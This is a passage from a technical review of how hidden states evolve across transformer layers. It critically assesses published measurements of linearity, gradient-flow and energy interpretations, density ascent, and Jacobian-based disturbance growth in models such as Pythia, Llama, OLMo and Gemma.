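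Their score is $1 - e^2$, where $e$ is the length of the error divided by the length of the true state. Unlike the usual $R^2$, it compares the prediction with a guess of zero rather than a guess of the average. If the states at a layer have an average of length 10 and typically lie 1 unit away from it, guessing the average for every prompt already scores 0.99.

Copying the previous state is a more useful baseline, and Kayal and Dashti report it for five subjects. Averaged over all layers, the error was 0.245 for copying and 0.190 for the operator. The error of copying is the step itself, so the share of the squared step that the operator explains is roughly

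$$1 - \left(\frac{0.190}{0.245}\right)^2 \approx 0.40.$$

The operator explains about 40% of the squared step, but that figure may not apply to the interior transitions, because the first three transitions and the last contribute nearly half of the operator's average error. An interior score of 0.99 means an error of 0.1, which copying the current state would also achieve if each step were a tenth as long as the next state. Without a copying baseline for each layer, the 0.99 shows that one matrix can predict the next state closely, but not that it can predict the change.

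The poor fits at the first and last layers don't prove that those steps are nonlinear either. Hidden states grow with depth, and least squares penalises an error of 10 equally whether the state has length 1 or 100, so the late layers largely determine the shared operator. A first layer that follows a different linear rule would then fit poorly despite being linear. When Quemy fitted a separate affine map to each layer, the first layer's map explained 73% of the variance of its step in Pythia-160M, although this was for averaged paths in 16 components. At the last layer, the final normalisation may account for some of the nonlinearity.

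Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear version of DMD, which uses a kernel to compare states through a much larger set of observables. Its best error was 0.64, and they take this as a reason to prefer the linear version. But 0.64 is far worse than the error from copying, so the result mainly shows that this kernel method failed on their data. A fairer test would compare the linear version with a nonlinear method that improves on copying.

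### Subject fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti also used the operators to compare subjects. They ranked each operator's modes by their contribution to the paths and kept the top 50. They called the subspace spanned by these modes the subject's fingerprint. They measured the distance between two fingerprints as $d = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$, where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between their best-matched directions.

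In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as science or humanities, in 72% of cases, compared with 24% by chance. The fingerprints were also reproducible. When Kayal and Dashti fitted separate fingerprints to two halves of each subject's questions, a subject's fingerprint from one half was closest to its own fingerprint from the other half in 97% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance. Some groupings crossed categories. For example, computer security and econometrics were both close to machine learning. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model applies the same kind of quantitative reasoning to these subjects.

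These results establish that questions on different subjects occupy different directions in activation space. They don't show that the model *transforms* the subjects differently, because Kayal and Dashti, as they acknowledge, didn't compare the fingerprints with a subject's average state or its principal components. That comparison matters because the share of neighbours in the same category was again 72% when they used all 100 modes. With all the modes included, the fingerprint is the space of all the operator's possible outputs, and neither the eigenvalues nor the ranking of modes affects it. If the operator mostly copies, this space is close to the leading principal directions of the states.

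Dhor and Chen tested more directly whether Koopman modes reveal how a model computes its output. They used a richer set of observables and treated attention as an outside input. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences that it must complete with the name of the person who receives something. Removing the eight most relevant modes at layer 9 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 25%, while removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%. Removing random directions never changed the preference by more than 7%.

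In all three of Dhor and Chen's models, the eigenvalues became more reproducible with more data, but the choice of modes was less reproducible. The subspaces of the top 16 modes from independent samples had a median agreement of only 0.29. The copying problem also recurs in the space of observables. Dhor and Chen warn that observables that barely vary produce an almost perfect fit with $A$ close to the identity, even though they contain no information.

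### Curvature from a bent cloud

Quemy's comparison avoids the copying problem because the maps predict the step itself. The quadratic map also performed best at all 24 transitions of Pythia-410M. But the comparison used only 16 principal components, and leaving out the other dimensions can make a linear rule look nonlinear.

Suppose three states lie on a parabola, at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a layer applies a linear rule that adds the second coordinate to the first. If we record only the first coordinate, states at −1, 0 and 1 take steps of 1, 0 and 1. The best affine prediction is 2/3 for all three, with an $R^2$ of 0, while the quadratic $x^2$ is exact. The curvature comes from the arrangement of the states, in which the unrecorded coordinate is the square of the recorded one. In a Gaussian cloud, the average of an unrecorded coordinate depends linearly on the recorded ones, so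 the average step of a linear layer does too.

Quemy built an artificial flow to measure this effect. At each transition, Quemy moved the real states with an affine map fitted in all 768 dimensions, then added to each token the part of the step that the map missed for another, randomly chosen token. A second version applied the same construction to a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real states.

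| Flow, seen in 16 components | Transitions where the quadratic map wins | Median gain in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real averaged paths | 12 of 12 | 0.083 |
| Artificial affine flow, real states | 12 of 12 | 0.074 |
| Artificial affine flow, Gaussian cloud | 0 of 12 | −0.002 |

Almost 90% of the quadratic map's advantage also appears in an artificial flow that is affine by construction. The 12 wins are good evidence that a quadratic map predicts better with 16 components, but not that the layers themselves are nonlinear. With 64 components the gap between the flows widens, with the quadratic map's advantage at 0.042 in the real flow and 0.018 in the artificial one, so some of the curvature is probably real.

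### What remains at full width

To measure the nonlinearity directly, Quemy used all 768 dimensions and trained a small neural network to improve on the affine map. Such a network might miss some of the nonlinearity, so Quemy also added a known nonlinear term amounting to 10% of the step and checked how much of it the network recovered. The network recovered 55% of the term for averaged paths and 62% for individual states, and Quemy corrected the final estimates accordingly.

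For averaged paths, the affine map explained 58% to 91% of the step's variance. The nonlinear share, meaning variance that depends on the token's own state but that no affine map can predict, was only 3.4%. For 64,000 individual states, the affine map explained 45% to 92%, and the nonlinear share ranged from 2% to 25% across layers, with a median of 17%. At some layers, a large part of the step's variance falls in neither category. It may depend on other tokens through attention, or on the state in a way that the small network couldn't learn.

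The 3% figure therefore justifies an affine description of how the average state before "dog" changes. The relevant figure for the vector that a model actually computes is 17%. Averaging over contexts hides most of the nonlinearity, which suggests that the nonlinearity depends more on context than on the token. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) found the same dependence by replacing one MLP of GPT-2 Medium with a fitted affine map. It listed 221 tokens for which the replacement clearly hurt prediction. Of the 149 that occurred often enough in other Wikipedia articles to retest, only 47 met the same threshold there, and the amount of harm per token had a correlation of 0.04 between the two sets of articles.

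### A good fit can still break the model

The MLP's output is part of the step, so copying can't inflate the $R^2$ of a linear fit to it. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted an affine map to each MLP in three small models. The $R^2$ on new data ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, sometimes changing sharply between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but their layer-by-layer $R^2$ profiles are quite different, so training must determine much of the linearity. The profiles were similar on Wikipedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles.

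Whipp also put the affine maps back into the models and measured the rise in perplexity.

| MLP replaced (counting from 0) | $R^2$ | Median $R^2$ of single coordinates | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| Llama-160M, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

Layer 1 of GPT-2 has a high overall $R^2$ because of one output direction with an enormous variance, and the typical coordinate is poorly predicted. Even so, replacing this MLP does little harm. In Llama-160M the fit is better by both measures, but the replacement nearly triples the model's perplexity from about 41. We therefore can't judge from the overall $R^2$ whether a layer is safe to replace.

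The measured linearity also depends on how the linear map is fitted. For the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2, a map trained with 3,000 steps of gradient descent had an $R^2$ of about 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution had an $R^2$ of 0.95. Stopping gradient descent too early would therefore make this MLP look strongly nonlinear.

Balogh found that the increase in perplexity varied just as widely in larger models. Replacing a single MLP in GPT-2 Large never raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9% at layer 10 and 513% at layer 0. Balogh also replaced four MLPs of GPT-2 Medium at once and fine-tuned the model, which improved perplexity by 10.2%. But fine-tuning the original model improved it by 14.8%, so the gain is not evidence that those MLPs were harmful.

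Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, argues that much of the important computation happens in the part of a layer's update that simple maps miss. Yoo fitted a separate low-rank linear map around each state, using its nearest neighbours, and ran the rest of the model from the predicted state. Larger prediction errors went with larger changes in the output, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. But larger errors of almost any kind would tend to disturb the output more. Adding random vectors of the same lengths as the errors would show whether the missed part of the update matters more than its size alone would suggest.

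## Whether representations move downhill on a landscape

A linear map fitted to a layer's steps can describe very different kinds of motion. Take the field

$$a(x) = Mx, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $(M + M^\top)/2$, and an antisymmetric part, $(M - M^\top)/2$. Here

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

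The symmetric part pulls every point straight towards the origin. The antisymmetric part moves each point at right angles to its position, so the point circles the origin. Together they make each point spiral inward. A point that starts at (1, 0) completes one turn in $\pi$ units of time, and by then it is 0.04 from the origin.

The inward pull on its own is a gradient flow, meaning that the velocity points straight down the slope of a potential $U$:

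$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla U(x), \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = -\lVert \nabla U \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

In this case $U = \tfrac12 \lVert x \rVert^2$. No potential can produce the circulation, because a point that always moves downhill never gets back to where it started.

But $U$ also falls along the spiral, and just as fast as without the rotation, because the circulating part is always perpendicular to the slope. So a quantity that falls from layer to layer doesn't prove that the motion is a gradient flow. With finite steps, $U$ can also rise even when every step follows the gradient downhill. For $U = \tfrac32 x^2$, a gradient step of size 1 takes $x = 1$ to $-2$, and $U$ rises from 1.5 to 6.

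Saying that hidden states "descend a landscape" may mean that they move towards regions where states are dense, that they descend some other potential, or that each block lowers an energy that depends on the context. The first claim is about one particular potential, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the density of states, so it can be false even if another potential fits. The energy in the third claim differs from text to text, so a field fitted to averages over many texts can't show whether that claim is true.

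### Layers as steps of an optimiser

In *YuriiFormer*, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) interpret each block as a step of an optimisation algorithm, in which attention takes a gradient step on the tokens' interaction energy and the MLP then takes a gradient step on a potential energy that treats each token separately. If $v$ is a function whose derivative is the MLP's nonlinearity $\sigma$, the gradient of $\sum_k v(x_k)$ is $\sigma(x)$, applied entry by entry. A real MLP computes $W\sigma(Ax + b)$, which they describe as the same gradient after a change of coordinates and multiplication by a "preconditioner" $W$.

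In optimisation, a preconditioner is usually positive definite, so it turns the step by less than 90 degrees and the step still points downhill. Nothing in a transformer forces $W$ to be positive definite. An MLP with the ReLU nonlinearity, $\max(z, 0)$, can compute any linear map, because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so it can compute the pure rotation above, which no potential can produce.

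Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, work out when the gradient is exact. In attention, the key matrix has to equal the value matrix, and the query matrix has to equal the output matrix. In the MLP, the down-projection matrix has to be the transpose of the up-projection matrix. Ordinary transformers don't tie any of these matrices together.

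Their energy also takes the token's own starting state $h$ as given, along with its context. With that much freedom, an energy always exists. Any step $v(h)$ whatsoever is an exact gradient step on the tilted plane

$$\epsilon(x \mid h) = -v(h) \cdot x.$$

The claim that a block lowers some conditional energy is therefore empty until someone restricts the energy, as the ties between weights do.

Zimin and colleagues call the objectives layer-dependent and the optimisers "design analogies rather than literal solvers", and they don't claim that transformers consistently minimise or maximise a fixed energy. Whether the energy rises or falls is also unsettled. The interaction energy rises with identity weights, but *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) writes attention as a step down a layer-specific version of the same energy.

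The analogy has had some success as a design tool. Zimin and colleagues added momentum, so that each token carries a velocity from layer to layer. This lowered the best validation loss on web text from 2.990 to 2.920 in a 12-layer model and from 2.758 to 2.702 in a 24-layer one. However, the 12-layer model also gained a table of starting velocities, which added 38.6 million parameters to the baseline's 123.6 million and may explain part of the improvement. Whatever its cause, the improvement is not evidence that representations in the original architecture move downhill on a landscape.

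### Models built to descend

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, looked for an energy function whose descent steps reproduce a transformer's forward pass, but only partly overcame the obstacles to finding one. A more direct approach is to design a transformer around an energy function and see what drawbacks this has.

If every layer takes a step down the same energy, all layers must share their weights. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, built such a model, which applies one block repeatedly. Each step is $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the energy and $\eta$ is a matrix. Without normalisation and for small steps, the energy changes at the rate

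$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -g^\top \eta\, g.$$

Only the symmetric part of $\eta$ contributes to the change in energy, so the energy can't rise as long as that part has no negative eigenvalues. The antisymmetric part can be anything, as in the spiral. With normalisation the conditions are stricter, and a token's energy is guaranteed to fall only once the earlier tokens have settled, because its landscape depends on them. In a model trained on nested list operations such as maximum and median, every token had less energy after 30 steps than at the start, though its energy could rise along the way.

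On web text, the energy-based model reached a validation loss of 3.47 with 90 million parameters, compared with 2.92 for an ordinary GPT with 124 million. But a transformer with shared weights and no energy, at 85 million parameters, reached 3.45, which is only slightly better. Nearly all of the gap between the energy-based model and GPT therefore comes from weight sharing and smaller size rather than the energy.

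Giving each block its own energy sacrifices much less performance. Xu and colleagues tied the weights within each layer but let the layers differ. Their models had about half the usual attention parameters and two thirds of the usual MLP parameters, and performed close to ordinary Llama-style models at a scale of hundreds of millions of parameters. The models took two descent steps per layer, and taking three or more did not consistently improve them. This counts slightly against the idea that layers work by reaching low energy, although Xu and colleagues suspect that the longer recursion is just hard to train.

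A derivation from an energy doesn't guarantee that the energy falls. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, checked CRATE, a vision model whose attention step is supposed to compress the tokens by lowering a sum of terms $\log \lambda$, with each $\lambda \ge 1$. The derivation uses the approximation

$$\log \lambda \approx (\lambda - 1) - \tfrac12(\lambda - 1)^2$$

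and then drops the first term. Descending what is left pushes $\lambda$ up. In a 12-layer test with attention alone, the quantity rose at every layer. The full objective, which has other terms, did fall over the first nine layers of the untrained model before rising again, but training then increased its value at nearly every layer.

### The prediction loss as a landscape

The prediction loss is an obvious candidate for the potential in a language model. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) made the following argument for image networks. To first order, a small step $v_l$ changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by $v_l \cdot \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_l$. If the steps together lower the loss, these products must sum to a negative number, so on balance the steps point partly down the loss surface.

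*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the cosine between a layer's update and the loss gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, and includes a figure for Pythia 6.9B. We can't tell from the sign alone how much of the motion is descent. With a cosine of −0.02, for example, 99.96% of the step's squared length is perpendicular to the gradient. The gradient also depends on the next token and the rest of the text, so each position has its own landscape.

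### Why density was a natural guess

Rigollet shows that idealised attention is the same as a clustering algorithm called blurring mean-shift, which moves points towards denser regions. Blur each token into a small Gaussian hill and add the hills up. Each token then climbs the logarithm of that sum:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \nabla_{x_i} \log \sum_j e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}.$$

On the unit sphere, $\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$, so the exponentials are proportional to the attention weights. The gradient is the attention output with identity weight matrices, apart from a factor $\beta$ that only changes the speed.

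The Langevin equation points the same way. If the noise has constant strength $b$, the Fokker-Planck equation leaves a density $p$ unchanged when

$$a = \tfrac12 b^2 \nabla \log p,$$

because the drift into dense regions then exactly offsets the spreading.

Quemy tested the general form $a(x) = D(x)\nabla\log p(x)$, where $D$ is a positive-definite matrix that may vary with position and $p$ is the density of the averaged paths of the whole vocabulary at one layer. Rigollet uses the density of the tokens in a single text, so either claim could be true without the other.

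### The sign test

Write $g = \nabla \log p$. If $a = Dg$, then

$$a \cdot g = g^\top D\, g > 0 \quad \text{wherever } g \ne 0,$$

which is just the definition of a positive-definite matrix. So the drift must lie within 90 degrees of the density gradient at every such state, whatever $D$ is. Adding an antisymmetric part to $D$ wouldn't change this, since it contributes nothing to $g^\top D g$. The test therefore also covers a drift that climbs the density while circulating around its peaks.

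Quemy estimated $g$ at each token as the average direction to its 48 nearest neighbours, which tend to lie on the denser side, and estimated the drift locally, as in the Langevin fit. The product was positive for 48% of tokens in Pythia-160M, and for 49% when Quemy paired each step with the gradient at some other token. On artificial clouds whose points do move toward higher density, it was positive 100% of the time, including when $D$ varied with position. In Pythia-160M, the share for single transitions ranged from 37% to 57%, and the average stayed at 48% to 49% from 16 to 128 components.

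To check whether the null result could be a failure of the method, Quemy drew 25,268 points from a Gaussian and moved them up the density gradient with added noise. The estimated gradient had a cosine of 0.914 with the exact gradient. The average cosine between the gradient and the step, after subtracting the shuffled value, was 0.61 to 0.91 depending on the noise, compared with −0.008 for the real model.

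A shift shared by all tokens could have hidden the effect. This shift makes up 76% of the squared step at the median transition, and adding the same proportion to the artificial cloud cut its reading from 0.90 to 0.42. Subtracting the average step restored the reading to 0.90. With the same correction, the real model's reading was −0.02. The reading was 0.05 on individual states, without averaging over contexts.

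A Gaussian cloud is an easier case than the real cloud, which is curved and has noisy rare tokens. Adding a known upward drift to the real states would be a stronger check, but it seems unlikely to close a gap between 48% and 100%.

### A field that changes at every layer

Integrating by parts gives the average of the product over the whole cloud:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[a \cdot \nabla \log p] = \int a \cdot \nabla p \, dx = -\mathbb{E}_p[\mathrm{div}\, a].$$

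A drift that climbs the density therefore has to compress the cloud on average. In equilibrium, noise spreads the cloud out again by the same amount, but there is no reason to expect a transformer to be in equilibrium. Each layer moves the whole cloud somewhere new, and hidden states usually grow, which expands the cloud. A pure shift has an average product of exactly zero, and in a symmetric cloud the product is positive half the time, much like the measured result.

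So density ascent was worth testing, but it was never very likely to describe the whole drift. The test also doesn't rule out a weaker pull towards dense regions, because a general expansion of the cloud could cancel that pull out.

### Another potential, and what circulates

A drift that ignores density can still descend something else. After subtracting the average step, Quemy fitted the best cubic potential to each transition, whose slope is a quadratic field, and compared it with an unrestricted quadratic field. In 16 dimensions the unrestricted field has 2,448 coefficients, whereas a cubic potential has 968 that affect the slope. The potential still recovered 55% to 96% of the variance that the unrestricted field explained. The remaining 4% to 45% is the rotational share,

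$$1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{potential}}}{R^2_{\text{quadratic}}}.$$

As with the apparent nonlinearity, part of this comes from looking at only 16 components.

| Flow, seen in 16 components | Rotational share |
|---|---|
| Real averaged paths | 4–45% |
| Artificial flow with the affine map fitted at full width | 3–42% |
| Artificial flow with only the symmetric part of that map | 1–23% |

The affine flow rotates about as much as the real one, so the rotation comes mainly from the linear part of the layers. The symmetric flow also appears to rotate, even though it can't rotate in the full space.

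A small example shows why. Let a state $(x, y, z)$ take the step $(0, z, y)$, which is exactly downhill on $U = -yz$. Suppose that all tokens have $z = x$ and that we record only $x$ and $y$. The recorded step is then $(0, x)$, whose matrix has an antisymmetric part, so we see rotation that the full step doesn't have. A reading of 20% could therefore be entirely an artefact, but a reading near 45% is higher than any this control produced.

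The exact shares also depend on how strongly the fit penalizes large coefficients. Making the penalty a hundred times larger raised the rotational share of the last transition from 4% to 19%, but the ranking of the transitions stayed the same. The symmetric share of the fitted linear maps ranged from 0.53 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for shuffled data. It was highest at the final layer, which is consistent with Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that late-layer Jacobians are nearly symmetric.

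Most of the explainable, token-specific drift is thus compatible with a potential, but the potential differs at each transition, so the twelve good fits don't show that representations descend a single landscape through the whole network. Fitting one potential to all transitions would test directly whether they do. Quemy hasn't identified what the fitted potentials represent, or whether attention or the MLP causes the rotation.

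All of these measurements come from Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. The split into potential and rotational parts describes averaged paths, and individual states could circulate more, since averaging over contexts hides most of their nonlinearity. Rigollet's version of the density claim has not been tested in these models. One could test it by comparing each token's attention output with the direction in which the tokens of its own text are densest.

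## How disturbances grow, shrink and rotate across layers

If hidden states ran down into a valley, two states that started a little apart would end up closer together. We can test this without knowing the potential, by changing a state slightly at one layer and following the difference through the later ones. For a small disturbance $\delta_l$ of the last token's state,

$$\delta_{l+1} \approx J_l\,\delta_l, \qquad J_l = I + R_l.$$

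$J_l = I + R_l$ is the layer's Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in output coordinate $i$ per unit of change in input coordinate $j$. The identity $I$ represents the residual stream carrying the disturbance forward unchanged, and $R_l$ is the Jacobian of the layer's step. The product $J_{L-1}\cdots J_0$ gives the combined effect of all the layers. The mask prevents a change in the last token from affecting earlier tokens, so the product doesn't need to account for them.

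### Growth that eigenvalues miss

A Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions in one application. Its eigenvalues describe what happens if the same matrix acts again and again. Disturbances eventually die out if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, and a complex pair means that they also rotate. In the short run the two can disagree badly. Take

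$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of the matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] are 0.5, yet the first application takes (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), and the vector doesn't become shorter than 1 until the eighth application. The matrix's singular values are about 10.02 and 0.025.

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which may be complex. Its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal, but $A$ is not. The entry 10 is its non-normal part. Without it, $A$ would halve every vector.

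A transformer has only a few dozen layers, each with a different Jacobian, so growth in the short run matters more than the eventual outcome. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, therefore use finite-time Lyapunov exponents,

$$\chi_i = \frac{1}{T}\ln s_i,$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the product of $T$ layers' Jacobians. For three applications of $A$ the largest exponent is 0.67, which means that a disturbance can nearly double per layer, although the long-run exponent is $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$.

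The same difficulty affects attractors, which are sets of states that nearby states approach over time and then stay close to. Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that models have between 6 and about 100 layers, so such notions need finite-time versions too. For a transformer, we can ask whether a displaced state gets closer to its usual path by the final layer.

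### Teleported states

Fernando and Guitchounts tried this with very large displacements in Llama 3.1 8B. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two principal components and turned each grid point back into a full state by adding the overall average. While running the model on one prompt, a famous line from the film *2001*, they replaced the real state at the input of layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with one of these artificial states.

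Paths displaced at layer 7, 15 or 23 came back close to their usual course in the two-dimensional plot. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and displacement at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Fernando and Guitchounts compare the recovery to a "pseudo-attractor" and suggest that the network may correct its own errors.

Another possible explanation is that later layers add large vectors that hardly depend on the state, which makes the displacement look smaller without correcting it. Suppose the usual state is (10, 0), the displaced state is (10, 5), and the remaining layers add (90, 0) to both. The states end at (100, 0) and (100, 5). They are still 5 units apart, but the angle between them has fallen from 27 degrees to 3, and they look almost identical on a plot that fits the whole path.

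This explanation also fits the failures at layers 31 and 0. At layer 31, hardly any additions remain. At layer 0, the real states are short vectors, so a displacement on the scale of the whole path is much larger than they are, and after normalisation the next layers receive a vector pointing in an entirely different direction.

The two accounts differ on the distance in the full space, which shared additions leave unchanged and an attractor shrinks. Fernando and Guitchounts report smaller final errors for the middle layers than for layers 0 and 31, but not whether those errors were smaller than the original displacement. They also don't report whether the model still predicted the right next word, which matters because the artificial states had lost everything outside two dimensions. Even if the distance did shrink, attention could have caused this by copying the lost information back from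 the other tokens, if those kept their states. Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that teleportation shows how a model responds to subtler changes, and they propose adding noise or swapping in states from other texts.

### Small disturbances, part by part

Jaca and colleagues used much smaller disturbances. They changed the embedding of one token by around $10^{-4}$ in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and measured the size of the resulting difference after each layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The same happened in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

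Shared additions would produce the level stretch, where the disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. The stretch is only weak evidence against a middle-layer attractor, because the model is not Llama and the disturbances were thousands of times smaller than a teleportation.

The late decline is better evidence of correction. The residual stream passes a disturbance on at full size, so the disturbance can shrink only if the layers add something that points partly against it. The final normalisation could be responsible instead, but only at the last recorded point.

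To find out which parts of a layer cause the growth, Jaca and colleagues computed a Jacobian for each part. The largest singular value of the MLP's Jacobian was above 1 at every layer, and on average the MLP also enlarged disturbances in random directions in all but the first few layers. Attention averages the disturbed values of the tokens, which can't enlarge a disturbance beyond what the weight matrices do, but the disturbance also changes the attention weights, and this can enlarge it further. The largest singular value of attention's Jacobian was also above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

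They describe normalisation as the opposing force. For RMSNorm with $\gamma = 1$, the Jacobian is

$$J_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{h h^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right), \qquad S = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Normalisation removes the part of a disturbance that points along the state and divides the rest by $S$, the typical size of the state's entries. With $S = 20$, an MLP that stretches its normalised input fivefold adds a disturbance a quarter as large as the original. The division shrinks a disturbance only if $S$ is above 1. With entries of around 0.1, normalisation makes a disturbance ten times larger, which may be why disturbances grow so fast in the early layers, where states have small norms.

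We therefore can't tell from a singular value above 1 in the MLP or attention whether the total disturbance in the residual stream grows. In the last layers, the MLP stretched disturbances the most, yet the total disturbance was falling.

Jaca and colleagues also varied the size of the initial disturbance. In the level part of the network, the size of the later disturbance scaled as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling one roughly doubles the other. This confirms that Jacobians describe disturbances of this size well. The proportionality is not a sign of chaos, because any smooth function responds in proportion to a small enough change. The relation broke down below a certain size because the model's 16-bit numbers can't represent smaller differences.

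### The Jacobians of Llama, OLMo and Gemma

The most detailed measurements come from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText passages. For OLMo, they repeated this at three points in pretraining, including the random initial weights as a control.

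They call these Jacobians exact, which is true for the function they differentiated. But they passed each state through an isolated copy of its layer, as though the text had only one token. That token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so a disturbance can't change any attention weights. In the real run, the token divides its attention among all the tokens before it. The matrices therefore describe the MLP well but misrepresent attention's contribution.

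For most of the analysis they also averaged the 1,000 Jacobians of each layer. An average can behave quite unlike its members. Let one context rotate disturbances by 90 degrees and another by −90 degrees:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging Jacobians over many contexts mainly keeps the effects that are the same in all of them. For example, a set of rotations can average to zero even though each one preserves the size of every disturbance. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual and average Jacobians from a middle layer to the last in four open language models, and found that the average had different singular values from the individual ones.

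The main result concerns what Fernando and Guitchounts call self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it sends them to. A symmetric matrix scores 1, and two random sets of directions in 4,096 dimensions score 0.016.

| Average self-alignment | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
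| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

They summarise this as a passage from "rotation-dominated" early layers to "near-symmetric" late ones, and say that training creates it. But the untrained OLMo already has an upward trend, with a score of 0.016 at the first layer and nearly symmetric layers after it. Training lowered the scores at all depths, most in the early and middle layers, so it reshaped an existing trend.

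"Rotation" is also the wrong word for the early layers, which are closer to the matrix $A$ than to a rotation because they read from one set of directions and write to another. A matrix that rotates separate planes and stretches each by a different amount is normal, and its self-alignment is 1. A pure rotation stretches all directions equally, whereas the largest singular value of Llama's early layers is about a million times the smallest. The Henrici departure, a second measure, is 0 for any normal matrix, including rotations, and 1 for a matrix with only a non-normal part. It fell from 0.91 in Llama's early layers to 0.47 in the late ones.

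The late layers are nearly symmetric mostly because of the identity in $J = I + R$. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the identity, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer of Llama. They correctly conclude that the steps themselves are non-normal at all depths and that the identity increasingly dominates. The size of $R$ relative to $J$ fell from 0.96 to 0.52. As states grow longer, the factor $1/S$ in the Jacobian of normalisation would produce such a fall by itself, so late layers may look more symmetric even if their steps do not become more symmetric.

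In Llama's middle layers, only 17% to 30% of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues were above 1 in absolute value. This is weak evidence that teleported states recover, because these layers are strongly non-normal and their eigenvalues are a poor predictor of what happens over a few steps.

### Almost all eigenvalues are complex

About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs at every layer of every model, from which Fernando and Guitchounts infer that trained transformers route information through rotations at all depths. Random matrices have about as many. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?*, proved that an $n \times n$ matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers has on average about

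$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

real eigenvalues when $n$ is large. For $n = 4{,}096$ that is 51, which leaves 98.8% complex. The number hardly varies from one random matrix to the next: the variance formula in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) gives a standard deviation of 5.5. Nor does it depend on the normal distribution, since *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same average for matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1. Adding the identity raises every eigenvalue by exactly 1, so it doesn't change how many are real.

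A share of 98% corresponds to about 80 real eigenvalues, slightly more than expected by chance. The trained Jacobians are therefore no more "rotational" than random ones by this count. The count also doesn't measure how far each pair rotates a disturbance. An eigenvalue of $1 + 0.001i$ is complex, but it turns a disturbance by only 0.06 degrees per layer. It would be more informative to compare the eigenvalues' angles with those of a random matrix of the same size, or with those of the untrained OLMo, whose eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1 after the first layer.

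### What an effective rank of seven means

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the average Jacobians together, from a chosen layer to the last, and computed the effective rank of the product:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

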